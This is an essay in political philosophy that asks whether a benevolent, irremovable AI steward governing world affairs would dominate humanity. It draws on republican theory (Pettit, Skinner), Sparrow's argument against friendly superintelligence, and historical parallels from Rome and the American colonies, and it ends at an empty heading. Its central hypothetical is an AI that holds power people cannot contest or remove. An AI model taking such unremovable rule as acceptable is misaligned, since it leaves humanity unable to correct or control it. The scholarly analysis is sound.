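# Collective domination of humanity by a global AI steward

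## Freedom as non-domination and the idea of an AI steward

In political philosophy, the problem of collective domination by artificial intelligence is whether an AI system that governed the world well, and left people free in their daily lives, would still be humanity's master. The problem comes from republicanism, a tradition of thinking about liberty that began in ancient Rome, was revived in the cities of Renaissance Italy, and supplied much of the language of the English, American and French revolutions. Republicans in this sense hold that being free means being secure against anyone's power to interfere at will, and that people lack this security even when their ruler is kind. Philosophers have mostly applied the idea to slaves, wives, employees and colonies, but a small recent literature applies it to AI.

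Suppose an AI steward, which may be one system or several acting as one, settles the common affairs of the whole world. It decides whether states may fight, how much carbon they may emit, on what terms they trade and which technologies anyone may build. It treats everyone well. Parliaments still meet and the steward hears them out, but when they disagree with it, its decision stands. It doesn't interfere in daily life. People live where they like, worship or don't, marry, quarrel and publish attacks on it. Nobody can remove it, whether by vote, lawsuit or revolt. Most people under it live better than their grandparents did. Have they lost any freedom, and if so, did that freedom belong to each person or to humanity as a whole?

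### The slave of a kind master

Individuals have lost very little liberty on the most familiar account of it, freedom as non-interference, which holds that a person is free in a choice as long as nobody blocks an option or attaches a penalty to it. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in *Leviathan* (1651), in which only physical obstruction counted as interference. Jeremy Bentham added threats, and in 1958 Isaiah Berlin defended a descendant of both views, which he called negative liberty. Berlin wrote that this kind of freedom has no logical connection with democracy or self-government, in a passage that Dawson and de Dijn quote in *Rethinking Liberty before Liberalism*. The philosopher Philip Pettit points out in an interview, geopolitique.eu's *What Is Republicanism?* (2024), that a despot who kept private violence down and made few laws might give his subjects more of it than a democracy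 would. The steward's rules on trade and technology would close some options, as any law does, but on this account a ruler that ended war and otherwise kept out of people's way would do a great deal for liberty.

Freedom as non-domination, the republican view of freedom, requires more than the absence of interference. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that power, even if it is never used. Berlin compared free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit, who has done more than anyone to revive the republican view, adds that there must be no doorkeeper able to shut them.

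The standard illustration of the republican view of freedom comes from Roman law. The historian Quentin Skinner (2016), in *Thinking about Liberty*, traces the view to the *Digest*, whose jurists divided all human beings into free persons and slaves. A destitute citizen might spend his life doing what others forced on him, while a slave whose master was benign or absent might face almost no interference. The law still counted the citizen free and the slave unfree, because the slave lived *in potestate*, in someone else's power.

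Skinner finds two reasons for this verdict in the Roman and early modern writers. The first is that a slave acts only by the master's silent permission, so each of his actions expresses the master's will as well as his own. This holds even for someone born into slavery who has not yet understood it. The second is psychological. People who know they are at someone's mercy begin to censor themselves, guessing at what might displease him. The first reason could apply to a steward without the second. After a century of good conduct, a steward might inspire no fear, and its subjects might speak their minds without worrying about its reaction, but they would still be acting by its permission. Anyone who calls such a steward a master on these grounds must therefore hold that acting by another's permission takes away freedom even without fear.

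In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, a conversation with Filip Biały, Skinner discussed social media companies' assurance that they will never use people's data against their interests. He thought the assurance missed the point because the companies can still use the data however they choose. One could give the same reply to an AI steward that promised to remain kind.

The classical utilitarians thought the republican view confused liberty with security, and some modern critics make a similar complaint. Ian Carter, whose objection Dawson and de Dijn summarise, thinks republicans have merely found good arguments that certain institutions best protect ordinary negative freedom. If Carter is right, the slave of a kind master has reason to worry only because the master's mood may change, or he may inherit debts or die. The AI steward is a hard test for both sides because it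 removes those risks. It has total power, and we can suppose its goodwill is as dependable as we like. A reader who sees nothing wrong with such a world probably sides with Carter.

Interference is not always domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard to show that some interference leaves a person's freedom intact. Republicans likewise hold that law need not dominate the people who live under it, provided they control it. Skinner's *Liberty as Independence* argues more generally that restrictions on a person's choices are neither necessary nor sufficient for unfreedom, because freedom in this sense is the status of having no master.

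### What makes a power a dominating one

Pettit's definition of domination has three conditions. In his 1996 wording, quoted by Hamilton, someone dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A year later, in his book *Republicanism*, Pettit changed the second condition to interference "on an arbitrary basis". Interference here means making a person's situation of choice worse, more or less intentionally. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit lists the main varieties as removing an option, replacing it with a penalised version, or misrepresenting the options through deceit, manipulation or a bluff.

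Whether the steward dominates humanity depends on what "arbitrary" means. Pettit took the word from the Latin *arbitrium*, a decision or judgement, and does not use it to mean capricious. In his 1997 book, interference is arbitrary when it depends only on the judgement of the one who interferes, so that nothing forces that judgement to track the interests and opinions of the people affected. A steward's interference would therefore be arbitrary even if it always consulted human interests, as long as it did so only because it cared about them and nothing forced it to. By 2016 Pettit had dropped interests from the definition and wrote simply of an ability to interfere without the other's permission or control.

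The two wordings can lead to different conclusions. A perfectly benevolent steward might not dominate anyone if power is arbitrary only when it fails to serve people's interests, but its benevolence makes no difference if power is arbitrary whenever its subjects do not control it. Republicans still argue about this. Frank Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, defends a conception that differs from the prevailing one, and Skinner reports that the early writers who built the theory never explained arbitrariness in terms of tracking interests. For them, it was enough that one person lived at another's discretion. The steward's power is arbitrary both on this early view and under Pettit's later definition.

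An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that domination comes in degrees and does not require total power. The steward has complete power over the world's public decisions. Its position presumably also gives it a great deal of power over private life, though it does not use that power.

### Private, public and external domination

Pettit distinguishes several relations in which a person or a people can be subject to such power. In private domination, other people or associations hold the power, as when an employer can dismiss workers at whim or a husband controls the money. The remedy is law, and under Pettit's "eyeball test" people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

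But someone has to make and enforce the law. Pettit remarks that a benevolent colonial government, local elite or despot might protect its subjects from each other perfectly well. Those subjects would still suffer public domination, or domination by their government, because it serves them out of goodwill and nothing obliges it to continue. Pettit asks that citizens be able to hold the state to terms that all of them accept. Not every law can match every citizen's wishes, but a person who loses out, say because the government builds a prison nearby, could then put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile will.

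A people that controls its own government may still face external domination, which is domination by an outside power. For Pettit, such powers could include stronger states, transnational churches, terrorist networks, multinational corporations and bodies such as the World Bank. A corporation might threaten to leave the country unless the government cuts its taxes. In the discussion after his 2015 lecture, Skinner gave the example of Greece, which was so deep in debt to its European partners that they could set terms much of the Greek electorate rejected. The American colonists had a similar grievance in 1776. Defenders of British rule told them that Westminster's laws bound people in Britain too, so neither population was worse off. The republican answer, as Pettit retells it for geopolitique.eu, was that the British lived under laws made by their own government, while the Americans lived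 under those of a foreign master.

The steward would probably do more to prevent private domination than any government has done. Its own domination would count as public if we describe it as the government of the world, or as domination of each people from outside if we describe it as a power over states that still run their own schools and courts. Colonial government is the closest precedent because it has elements of both.

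On Skinner's reading, the early republicans held that it is possible to live freely "if and only if you live under a ...". They reasoned that a law that does not reflect your will must reflect someone else's, so living under it makes you dependent on that other will, and to depend on another's will is to live as a slave. A whole people can be in this condition. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Skinner notes that Machiavelli used the same word, *servitù*, whether the master was a prince at home or a colonising power abroad.

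Hobbes thought it was confused to make a person's freedom depend on living in a free state. The citizens of Lucca had written *Libertas* on their gates, but he thought a man there need be no freer than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople. In his view, the Roman writers had praised the liberty of commonwealths, which had no bearing on the liberty of individuals. Skinner (2014), in *Free states and individual liberty*, replies that this fails to engage with the structure of the theory, which makes the liberty of the commonwealth a condition of individual liberty. The reply is fair, but the theory is weak if it requires laws to reflect each citizen's will. In a democracy of any size, plenty of laws fail to reflect the will of any given citizen, and it would be odd to call all those citizens slaves. Pettit's version, in which citizens share control over the terms of government, seems safer.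 Under either version, nobody in the steward's world is fully free, because nobody belongs to a body that controls the decisions on war, climate, trade and technology.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this theory to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly everything. He criticised the research programme that attributes the danger of such a machine to its motives and tries to ensure that it will be friendly. He began with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that computers in control might keep humans as pets, if humans were lucky. Sparrow objects that humans would still be pets even if their owners were kind. His argument has roughly the following steps.

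1. A superintelligent AI could interfere in humanity's choices, and people could not prevent it. (Sparrow takes this from the friendly-AI literature itself, whose contributors worry about the machine's motives because they expect it to outwit any attempt to limit its power.)
2. Whoever can interfere arbitrarily in another's choices dominates them, whether or not they have any wish to interfere.
3. Power over people is non-arbitrary only if they can contest its use and make their objections tell. Rulers must justify what they do in terms the ruled accept, and the ruled must be able to check them when they fail. The last of these checks is the power to overthrow the rulers.
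4. People could not overthrow a superintelligence.
5. Friendliness alters what the machine wants and leaves what it can do as it was.
6. Therefore a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity, and human beings would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has strong reason to stop the research that might produce it. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the position of a pet, as long as they recognize that they would be pets.

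Sparrow considers several ways a machine might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their good, but then it would be a benevolent dictator. It might act as an executive, asking people what they want and then doing it. Sparrow grants that this proposal has some merit, but replies that the machine would still be listening by choice. Or its designers might guarantee that it never wants to turn against people. He is less sure how to answer this, and admits that the idea strains republican intuitions. He concludes that a machine that could harm people if it wanted to still has them in its power, so freedom would require a machine incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with those limits would count as an agent. He adds that if its motives could not change, any mistake in them would be permanent.

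Given the republican premises, the argument is valid or very nearly so, and the steward fits the argument's description by stipulation. Other philosophers have replied mainly by asking what the alternatives are. The argument also has an internal difficulty, because Sparrow sometimes writes about what would happen to each of us and sometimes about what would happen to humanity, and he never says which of them the steward would dominate.

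The definition he borrows describes a relation between two parties, and his examples are women and employees at somebody's mercy. He also applies the eyeball test to individuals meeting one another. But the choices that the machine threatens are "humanity's choices", and the safeguard on which his third step relies belongs to no individual. Even under the best constitution, a single citizen cannot overthrow the government. If lacking that power were enough to make a person unfree, everyone would be unfree already. The power that would be lost must therefore be one that citizens hold together.

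If the victims are individuals, the steward dominates some eight billion people one at a time, since it could interfere in any life it chose, and the argument doesn't have to treat humanity as a single body. But this version has difficulty accounting for war, climate and trade. Pettit's definition covers choices that the dominated party is in a position to make, and no private person is in a position to decide whether the world's states disarm. If the victim is humanity as a whole, those are the choices at stake. Yet someone must then have been in a position to make them before the steward arrived, and humanity had no assembly that could.

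The two readings also call for different remedies. If engineers could somehow permanently bar the steward from private life, that would largely answer the individual complaint but do nothing to address the collective one. Skinner's thesis would link the two complaints again by making each person's freedom depend on the freedom of the body politic, but he and his sources are writing about a people with its own state, which humanity has never been.

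Sparrow also assumes that the machine would be the master, but Pettit restricts domination to relations between agents, and Hamilton, writing about the algorithms of advertising and social media, places much of the power with the companies that develop them. The steward may be a master in its own right, an instrument of its makers, or perhaps neither. A republican must also explain what people in the steward's world have lost if they are unfree, since they say what they think and live more or less as they would have lived anyway.

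## How a people can be dominated while its citizens live freely

The loss for people in the steward's world may lie in the decisions they make together. Empires have often left their subjects' religion, families and farms alone while keeping control of war, trade and taxes. Republican writers have long called a people in this position a people of slaves, however comfortably its members lived. That description is easiest to accept when the empire gives orders. It is harder to accept when a power seldom or never acts, because it isn't obvious that such a power controls anything. Philip Pettit's *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), an article about what freedom would mean among states, gives an account of how it could.

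### Control without interference

In Pettit's account, agents A and B can each be a person or an organised body such as a state. A controls what B does if A wants B's choices to follow some pattern, acts on that wish, and thereby makes the pattern more likely than it would have been without A. Suppose a government would have opened its ports to an ally's warships nine times out of ten anyway, and the ally's pressure makes this certain. The ally then has some control, though not much.

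Each condition for control rules out some cases. A drought makes a government more likely to import grain, but it doesn't control the government, because a drought has no wishes. A foreign grain exporter may hope for those imports and profit from them, but it has no control if it does nothing to bring them about, or if it lobbies for them and the government ignores it.

But plenty of harmless influence would meet the three conditions. An economist who talks a finance minister out of a tariff wants a result, acts, and makes it more likely. Pettit therefore objects only to what he calls alien control. Honest advice isn't alien, because the minister can accept or reject it and has the same options as before.

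The obvious way to gain alien control is to interfere. Pettit gives the example of a state that wants to annex a territory. Once other states impose sanctions, it can no longer annex the territory without suffering economic losses. Other states might also send troops, or threaten to exclude it from important international agreements.

Invigilation is less active. A watches what B chooses, is ready to interfere if A dislikes the choice, and otherwise leaves B alone. In British English, an invigilator supervises an examination, and may do so without speaking to anyone. The candidates write whatever they like, but anyone who took out a phone would lose their paper. The invigilator therefore makes an honest examination more likely, even when nobody tries to cheat.

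Under intimidation, B believes that A is watching and avoids whatever might displease A. The belief can have this effect even if it is mistaken.

Pettit thinks control is strongest when it needs no action, and there are good reasons to agree. Troops and sanctions cost money and make enemies, and a power that has to keep using them evidently faces people who are still willing to defy it. Once the weaker side learns to anticipate the stronger side's wishes, the stronger side gets the same results without using either, and nobody can point to a wrong it has committed. It may even get more than it wanted, because people who have to guess what will annoy a hegemon tend to be cautious and give up some options it wouldn't have minded.

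### Three policies and a hegemon

Suppose a people must regularly decide what to do about a trade agreement with a large neighbour. It can keep the agreement (x), renegotiate it (y) or leave it (z). Left to itself, it would choose x with probability 0.6, y with probability 0.3 and z with probability 0.1. The neighbour, a hegemon, is content with x or y but would use its power to stop z.

In a hundred such decisions, the hegemon will have to step in about ten times. If the people then falls back on x and y in the usual proportion, it ends up with x in about 67 cases and y in about 33. The hegemon thus raises the probability that the people adopts a policy acceptable to the hegemon from 0.9 (0.6 + 0.3) to 1, and its control consists in that increase of 0.1. Anyone who measured the people's freedom by counting interferences would find ten in a hundred decisions, and might conclude that the people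 was nearly free.

Now suppose the people's politicians learn that proposing z is a waste of time and stop doing it. The hegemon never has to step in again, and the policies are still about two-thirds x and one-third y. The hegemon's control is also still 0.1, because control is measured against what the people would choose if there were no hegemon. A historian who later went through the archives might find no vetoes or threats and, after the first few years, no speeches in favour of leaving.

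| Situation | How often the hegemon interferes | Probability of a policy it accepts | Increase due to the hegemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hegemon | never | 0.9 | none |
| Hegemon blocks z | 1 decision in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| People stops proposing z | never | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hegemon objects only to w, which the people would never choose | never | 1 | 0 |

The quiet years after the people gives up on z don't prove that freedom requires more than non-interference. Jonah Goldwater reports that Carter and Matthew Kramer, another critic of the republicans, explain a slave's unfreedom by how likely interference is. They can say that the people is unfree to leave the agreement because any attempt would fail, whether or not anyone makes one. Goldwater himself goes further and argues that the cases republicans describe as unfreedom without interference do involve interference. One could likewise say that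 the hegemon's readiness to act already interferes with the people, because it replaces the option of leaving the agreement with that of leaving it and suffering the consequences.

The last row of the table is a better test. Here the hegemon would accept x, y or z and would object only to a fourth policy, w (say, a military alliance with the hegemon's rival), which the people has no inclination to adopt. The probability that the people adopts an acceptable policy is 1 with or without the hegemon, so if control means making a pattern more likely, the hegemon has no control. Yet it is as strong as before and could block w, or even x, whenever it chose. If domination is a matter of capacity, as in Pettit's definition, the hegemon dominates this people just as much as it dominated the people that wanted z.

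Pettit's later writing favours the second verdict. His 2016 article calls freedom a "modally demanding" benefit, meaning that a person must have it securely across a range of circumstances, including some that never arise. You are free only if you would have escaped interference even if you had wanted something else, or if others had turned against what you wanted. In the last row, the people as a whole meets neither condition. If its voters came to favour the alliance, the hegemon would stop them, and if the hegemon turned against the existing trade agreement, it would end that too.

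Another reason to prefer the capacity reading is that if a hegemon's hold were only the difference it made to the people's choices, a people could free itself by giving up the wishes that brought it into conflict with the hegemon. If it raised its children to think that leaving the agreement was absurd, the 0.1 would fall to zero within a generation or two, and the people would then count as independent. Isaiah Berlin saw the same problem in any view on which a person becomes freer by learning to want less.

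The numbers also depend on what the people would have chosen without a hegemon. In a textbook example, we can stipulate this choice. After a century of living beside a hegemon, or under a steward, nobody could say what the people would have chosen otherwise.

The capacity reading has its own problem, because almost any country could be overrun if enough of its neighbours joined forces. If that possibility alone counted as domination, no people would ever have been free. A republican therefore has to distinguish power that already exists from power that someone would first have to assemble. That distinction is hard to draw among states, whose alliances shift, but the steward's power clearly counts as domination, since it already exists and the steward needs nobody's help to use it.

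In the world's common affairs, the steward overrules parliaments that disagree with it, like the hegemon that blocks z. After some decades it might become like the hegemon that no longer needs to block anything, because parliaments would have stopped passing motions they knew it would overrule. A long record of agreement would then be weak evidence of freedom, although it could also arise because the steward was persuasive or because both sides had been right. Over private life the steward has power but no wish to control anything, which is closer to the last row of the table. People in its world have therefore lost control over their common affairs on either reading of domination, while their private freedom is in question only if an unused capacity to control them counts as domination.

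### Rome frees the Greeks

Rome's treatment of Greece is a rough historical parallel. In 197 BC a Roman army under Titus Quinctius Flamininus defeated Philip V of Macedon, who had kept garrisons in Greece at Corinth, Chalcis and Demetrias. The Senate then sent ten commissioners with a decree that the Greeks were to be free and live under their own laws. An online commentary, *Livy History of Rome*, describes the decree as the first official Roman document to address Greek freedom.

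The Aetolians, who had fought on Rome's side and expected more for it, thought Greece was merely changing masters. They noticed that the decree declared certain towns in Asia free but required Philip to hand over the great fortresses in Europe to the Romans. Flamininus told the commissioners that nobody would believe Rome unless it gave up every fortress. The commissioners weren't quite persuaded, because they feared that Antiochus, the king who ruled Syria and much of Asia, might invade. Rome released Corinth but kept its citadel, as well as Chalcis and Demetrias, for the time being.

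In the summer of 196 BC, at the Isthmian games near Corinth, a herald announced on Rome's behalf that the peoples Philip V of Macedon had ruled were free, without garrisons or tribute, and would live under their own laws. The crowd nearly crushed the Roman general Flamininus in its gratitude. Rome withdrew its last soldiers two years later, so it had kept its word if freedom means non-interference.

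But the Romans also decided which Greeks should belong to whom. They gave Corinth to the Achaean League, a federation of cities in the Peloponnese. Most of the Roman commissioners wanted to give Oreum and Eretria, two towns on the island of Euboea, to the king of Pergamum. The Roman general Flamininus spoke against it, and the Senate soon set both towns free. Their citizens could now govern themselves because Flamininus had taken their side at a meeting of Romans.

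In 192 BC Flamininus and other Roman envoys toured the Greek cities to keep them from going over to Antiochus. According to the Roman historian Livy, people at Demetrias had heard that Rome meant to give their city back to Philip. The envoys avoided denying the rumour outright because they did not want to offend Philip, whose friendship mattered more to them than the city's. Instead they reminded the assembly how much it owed Rome, saying that Philip had built a palace in the city so that its people would always have a master before their eyes. Eurylochus, the chief magistrate, answered that Demetrias was free only in appearance, and that everything in it went as the Romans wished. Flamininus called on the gods to witness the city's ingratitude, and the assembly panicked. A respected citizen named Zeno begged him in tears not to blame them all for one man's madness, and declared that they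 owed Rome their liberty and everything else they valued. Eurylochus fled to Aetolia.

Flamininus had not given an order, and no soldier had come near. Fear of what a Roman might do led the citizens to disown the statement that they weren't free, and that fear supports the statement. The scene calls for some caution, since Eurylochus belonged to a party that wanted Antiochus to come, and Zeno was an old friend of Rome who may have been sincere. Livy was also writing more than a century and a half later, and ancient historians composed the speeches in their books. Still, the scene closely fits Pettit's description of intimidation.

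Soon afterwards an envoy from Antiochus named Menippus told the Aetolians that the dignity of Greece lay in a freedom "supported by its own strength, and not dependent on the will of another". Livy's Latin word for "will" is *arbitrium*, from which Pettit took his "arbitrary". Republicans have rightly treated the line as a classic definition of a free people, though Livy attributed it to an enemy of Rome who was recruiting for a war. Antiochus himself had taken a different view in 196 BC, when Roman envoys told him to leave the free cities of Asia alone. He replied that the cities should receive their liberty as a favour from him, and not on Rome's orders.

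Greek politicians disagreed over how to live with such a power. In Bernadotte Perrin's translation of *Plutarch's Lives* (1921), an influential Achaean, Aristaenus, argues before the League's assembly that it should never oppose or displease the Romans in any way. The general Philopoemen listens for a while, then bursts out, asking him why he is so eager to see the fated end of Greece. Like the politicians who stop proposing z, Aristaenus was ruling out policies in case the Romans disliked them, rather than passing on a Roman demand.

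Rome eventually used its power. The League quarrelled with Sparta, one of its members, and passed a law barring cities from appealing to Rome on their own. *The Histories, Book XXXVIII, Chapters 3-11*, by the Greek historian Polybius, describes how leading Spartans whom the League had marked for banishment fled to Rome anyway, and how the Senate ordered their return. The dispute grew into a war, and in 146 BC the Romans defeated the League and destroyed Corinth.

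Someone who sides with Carter will say that the trouble all along was the serious risk the Greeks ran in 196 BC, which came true fifty years later. A republican would say that they would have lacked liberty even without that risk. We can't tell from the history whether that is right, because the risk was real.

### Parliament and the American colonies

In March 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper that the American colonists had bitterly resisted. At the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its power to make laws binding the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". The Act also declared void any resolution of a colonial assembly that denied this power. Most colonists celebrated the repeal and paid the declaration little attention. Their assemblies went on meeting, and Parliament did not press its claim for about a year. In 1767 it imposed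 new duties on tea, glass, paper and other goods.

People in London found it hard to see why anyone would talk of slavery over a small duty on tea. Joseph Priestley, the chemist and dissenting minister, explained why in *The Present State of Liberty in Great Britain and Her Colonies* (1769). If the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, he argued, the same power would let them take the colonists' last penny. There would be "nothing but arbitrary imposition on the one side, and humble petition on the other". A tax of any size therefore shows that somebody else decides how large it will be.

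Priestley also complained that members of Parliament lightened their own tax burden whenever they taxed America, which gave them a motive to continue until they had taken the last penny. The steward has no such motive, since it pays no taxes and gains nothing from anyone else's. But even if it never takes more than one penny, Priestley's point about the power itself would apply to it unchanged.

Richard Price, another dissenting minister and a friend of Priestley's, quoted the Declaratory Act in a 1776 pamphlet and wrote, "I defy any one to express slavery in stronger language." The following year he set out the general principle that individuals "held under the power of masters" are not free, however fairly and kindly their masters treat them, and that the same is true of communities. A country subject to another's legislature, in which it has no voice, is not governed by its own will, so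 Price considered it to be in a state of slavery. His argument did not depend on Parliament having governed America badly, though he thought it had.

Price also thought it worse for one country to be the slave of another than for a people to live under a despot of its own. Rulers across an ocean, he argued, never see the suffering they cause, have no sympathy for those who suffer, and know too little about local circumstances to judge what people can bear. This was a fair description of Westminster, but it would not fit a steward that knew more about conditions in each village than any parliament has and cared about the people there. Price's main argument, like Priestley's, therefore applies to a benevolent steward, but his argument that foreign rule is especially cruel does not.

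Enroth (2012), in *On the Uses of Republican Liberty in Global Political Theory*, treats Price's argument as one of a series of extensions that have kept the republican tradition going, as each generation applied the language of servitude to some new institution. He warns that each extension risks weakening the meaning of "servitude" by applying it more widely. Price was describing an identifiable master with a will to impose. Some recent republicans have applied the same language to the global economic order, which has no such master. A steward that made decisions would be closer to Price's case.

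The extension was also awkward because about one in five people in the colonies was literally a slave. Samuel Johnson asked in 1775 why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers. His remark shows that a people can throw off an outside master while many people in the country remain at the mercy of masters inside it. It doesn't refute Price, who had no sympathy with slavery himself.

In 1778, with the war going badly, Parliament promised to stop taxing the colonies for revenue. By then Congress wanted independence, and it turned down the offer. It had a good republican reason to refuse, since any later Parliament could have withdrawn the promise. An AI steward might be able to bind itself permanently. But even if Parliament could have done that, the colonists would still have had to accept terms that Parliament chose.

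### Three tests of domination

Pettit proposes a rough test for each kind of domination, because nobody can say in the abstract how much protection from another's power is enough. The steward's subjects should easily pass the eyeball test, which is for private domination, in their dealings with one another.

Pettit's test for public domination is the tough-luck test, which citizens pass if they can attribute a decision that goes against them to bad luck rather than to a hostile, indifferent or partial will. Under a human government, passing is a good sign that the citizens are in control, since rulers whom nobody controls usually come to favour somebody. It is a much worse sign under the steward. A farmer who loses her land to one of the steward's reservoirs may be sure that the decision was impartial and that the steward was sorry about it, so she can call it tough luck. But Pettit wants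 her to be able to do so because the government acts on terms that she and her fellow citizens have imposed, and they have imposed none on the steward.

The straight-talk test is for external domination. A people passes if its representatives can speak plainly to representatives of other states and of bodies such as international agencies. They may bargain and conceal their positions, but nobody has to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and nobody is entitled to talk like a master. Pettit admits that the test is less vivid than the eyeball test. The assembly at Demetrias failed it almost completely, and Priestley's contrast between imposition and petition expresses much the same idea.

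Pettit thinks a free people needs protection only in what he calls its sovereign liberties, the choices that every people could make at the same time without taking them away from others. These don't include attacking a neighbour, emptying a shared fishing ground or adding freely to climate change. A people therefore can't complain merely because the steward stops it from invading others or burning all the coal it wants. Pettit leaves it to the states to work out where such limits lie, through a long debate among themselves. A state can accept tight limits under a treaty and remain free, because it endorsed them. The steward could impose exactly the same limits, but no state would have had the power to refuse them.

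Suppose a country's environment minister goes to the steward to argue against the country's carbon quota. She can tell it bluntly that the figures are wrong and the method is unfair, because the steward doesn't punish candour. A minister from a small country today would have to be much more careful with a great power that buys its exports and guarantees its borders. If straight talking means speaking without fear, the minister who argues with the steward passes the test better than most diplomats today.

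But she has only her arguments. She has no vote to withhold and no treaty to leave, and she can't look for another protector, as Eurylochus did in Aetolia and the Americans did in France. The steward may listen carefully and even raise the quota. If it doesn't, she can only ask again, so she is in a supplicant's position even though she doesn't sound like one.

The steward may never talk like a master, though it could do so with impunity. The test therefore gives two answers, much as the arithmetic did in the case of the unwanted alliance. The minister has no reason to fear or flatter the steward, but it has a power over her country that her country doesn't control. Pettit would surely treat that power as decisive, since he rejects even a benevolent world policeman and thinks that outside power over a state extends to the lives of its citizens. His tests work well for rulers who have favourites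 and grudges, because people who live under such rulers soon learn to be careful what they say. Under a ruler that had neither, a people could show every outward sign of freedom and still have no effective say. Someone who thinks the outward signs are what matters will see nothing wrong with the minister's position.

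## Who does the dominating when the ruler is not a state

In Pettit's republican theory, only an agent can dominate. An agent is anything that has aims and acts on them, whether a person or an organised body. Anyone who thinks humanity would have a master under an AI steward should therefore be able to say which agent the master is. This is harder than when the ruler is a state. The Greeks could send envoys to the Roman Senate, and the Americans could petition the British Parliament. An AI steward isn't a state and may not be a single thing, so it is less clear whom a minister should address when she disputes her country's carbon quota.

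Republican theorists have already considered rulers that aren't states. Pettit lists three kinds of outside power: other states, private bodies such as companies and churches, and public bodies that states set up by treaty, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Each interferes in its own ways. A church has no troops, but it might threaten a country's believers with excommunication until their government gave way. A treaty body can withhold recognition or aid.

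The steward could belong to any of these kinds. One government might build it, a company might run it, or the world's states might found it together. For Pettit, even joint founding wouldn't rule out domination. He thinks a state stays free under limits it has accepted by treaty, but he also counts treaty bodies among the possible dominators. A government that can't pay its debts can hardly refuse the IMF's terms, even if an earlier government joined the fund freely. States that had founded a steward and could no longer dismiss it would be in its power too.

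### Hollow democracies

A company can dominate others while doing very little. *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni 2024) discusses corporations whose supply chains exploit workers in poor countries. The government of such a country may keep labour standards low, or overlook breaches, because the corporation could take its business elsewhere. Countries that protect workers better come under pressure to weaken those protections to keep jobs. Often the corporation doesn't have to threaten anyone, because ministers know it could leave and so they adjust their policies in advance, like the politicians who gave up proposing z.

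Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, calls the domination of individuals across borders transnational and the domination of states international. In Ronzoni's example the corporation does both, and it can mistreat the workers largely because it has already weakened the government that should protect them. She borrows the term "post-democracy" for a country in this condition. Such a country holds regular elections and nobody disputes its independence, but its leaders are so anxious to look responsible to investors that they fail to represent their voters.

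Ronzoni had worked out the underlying view with the political theorist Cécile Laborde in *What Is a Free State?* (2016). Pettit wants each state to be, in a slogan Gädeke quotes, "internationally undominated, domestically undominating". Laborde and Ronzoni ask what kind of world would let all states be internationally undominated at once. Jubb (2023), in *Taking Back Control*, summarises their answer as an international order that protects states through regulation, redistribution, constitutional rules, more democracy and counter-power (the means to push back against the strong), so that citizens don't lose control of their institutions. A state can therefore be unfree while it keeps its flag, its parliament and its army. The states in the steward's world keep all of these, but they would be hollow in this sense on war, climate, trade and technology.

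Jubb thinks this picture puts too much blame on outsiders. He draws on the political scientist Peter Mair's history of the European Union, in which national politicians handed one area of policy after another to European institutions without any foreign power forcing them to. Voters then had less to decide at home and began to withdraw from politics. Their withdrawal made politicians' positions less secure, which gave politicians a reason to hand over even more.

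A steward might well acquire its position in the same way. It would decide difficult questions well and spare ministers the blame for unpopular answers, so each government would have reasons to hand over one more decision. Jubb's point complicates the account of how a people comes to have a master, but it doesn't show that the people has none. A man who sold himself into slavery would still have had a master. The important question for a republican would be whether the governments could take the decisions back.

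### Power that comes from rules

Laborde distinguishes two kinds of domination by the source of the dominator's power. Agent-relative domination, such as a gunman's over someone in an alley, rests on the dominator's own attributes, such as strength, wealth or intelligence. Systemic domination, such as a slave-owner's, rests on an established set of rules and customs. Blunt (2015) reports this distinction in *On the Source, Site and Modes of Domination* and notes that even Laborde's systemic domination needs agents to carry it out. Laborde's examples include transnational corporations, which gain advantages over others from the rules of the world economy.

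A steward that ruled simply because it had outwitted everyone would be like the gunman. It would be more like the slave-owner if it ruled because laws gave it authority, officials carried out its rulings, and ministries had long ago closed the departments that used to do its work. People can in principle end systemic domination by changing the rules. But nobody can remove the steward, so even if its power began with an office, that power must now rest partly on its ability to keep the office against everyone's wishes.

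Laborde (2013), in *Republicanism and Global Justice*, also argues that republicans should curb the global inequalities that underpin what she calls capability-denying domination. A capability, in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, is a real ability to do something that matters in one's society, such as feeding a family or appearing in public without shame. People who lack such abilities can't easily refuse the terms others offer them. In a passage that Enroth quotes, Laborde argues that the republican ideal requires lifting people out of absolute poverty and reducing large inequalities by curbing the power of dominant states.

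The steward would very probably meet the first demand, and could do so faster than any aid programme. It would also curb the dominant states, but it could do that only by being stronger than all of them. Laborde's reason for curbing a dominant state would then apply equally to the steward.

Blunt goes further than Laborde and argues that a system of rules can dominate people even when no official has any discretion over them. He is arguing against Frank Lovett, who holds that power isn't arbitrary if publicly known and impartially applied rules constrain it, whoever wrote them. Blunt imagines a perfected version of apartheid South Africa, in which the white minority writes discriminatory laws and independent judges apply them exactly. A member of the majority always knows how the law will treat her and can take a white citizen to court for breaking it. By Lovett's standard, nobody dominates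 her. Lovett accepts this result but says the regime is unfair, which he treats as a separate fault from domination. Blunt answers that the minority exercised arbitrary power when it wrote the laws, because the majority had no part in making them and can't change them.

Blunt's argument is stronger, at least where peoples are concerned. The American colonists objected to Parliament setting the tea duty, not to customs officers applying it erratically. A steward that published all its rules and always followed them would satisfy Lovett, and its subjects could plan their lives with confidence, but they would have no more say in the rules than the colonists had in the duty.

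### Domination without a dominator

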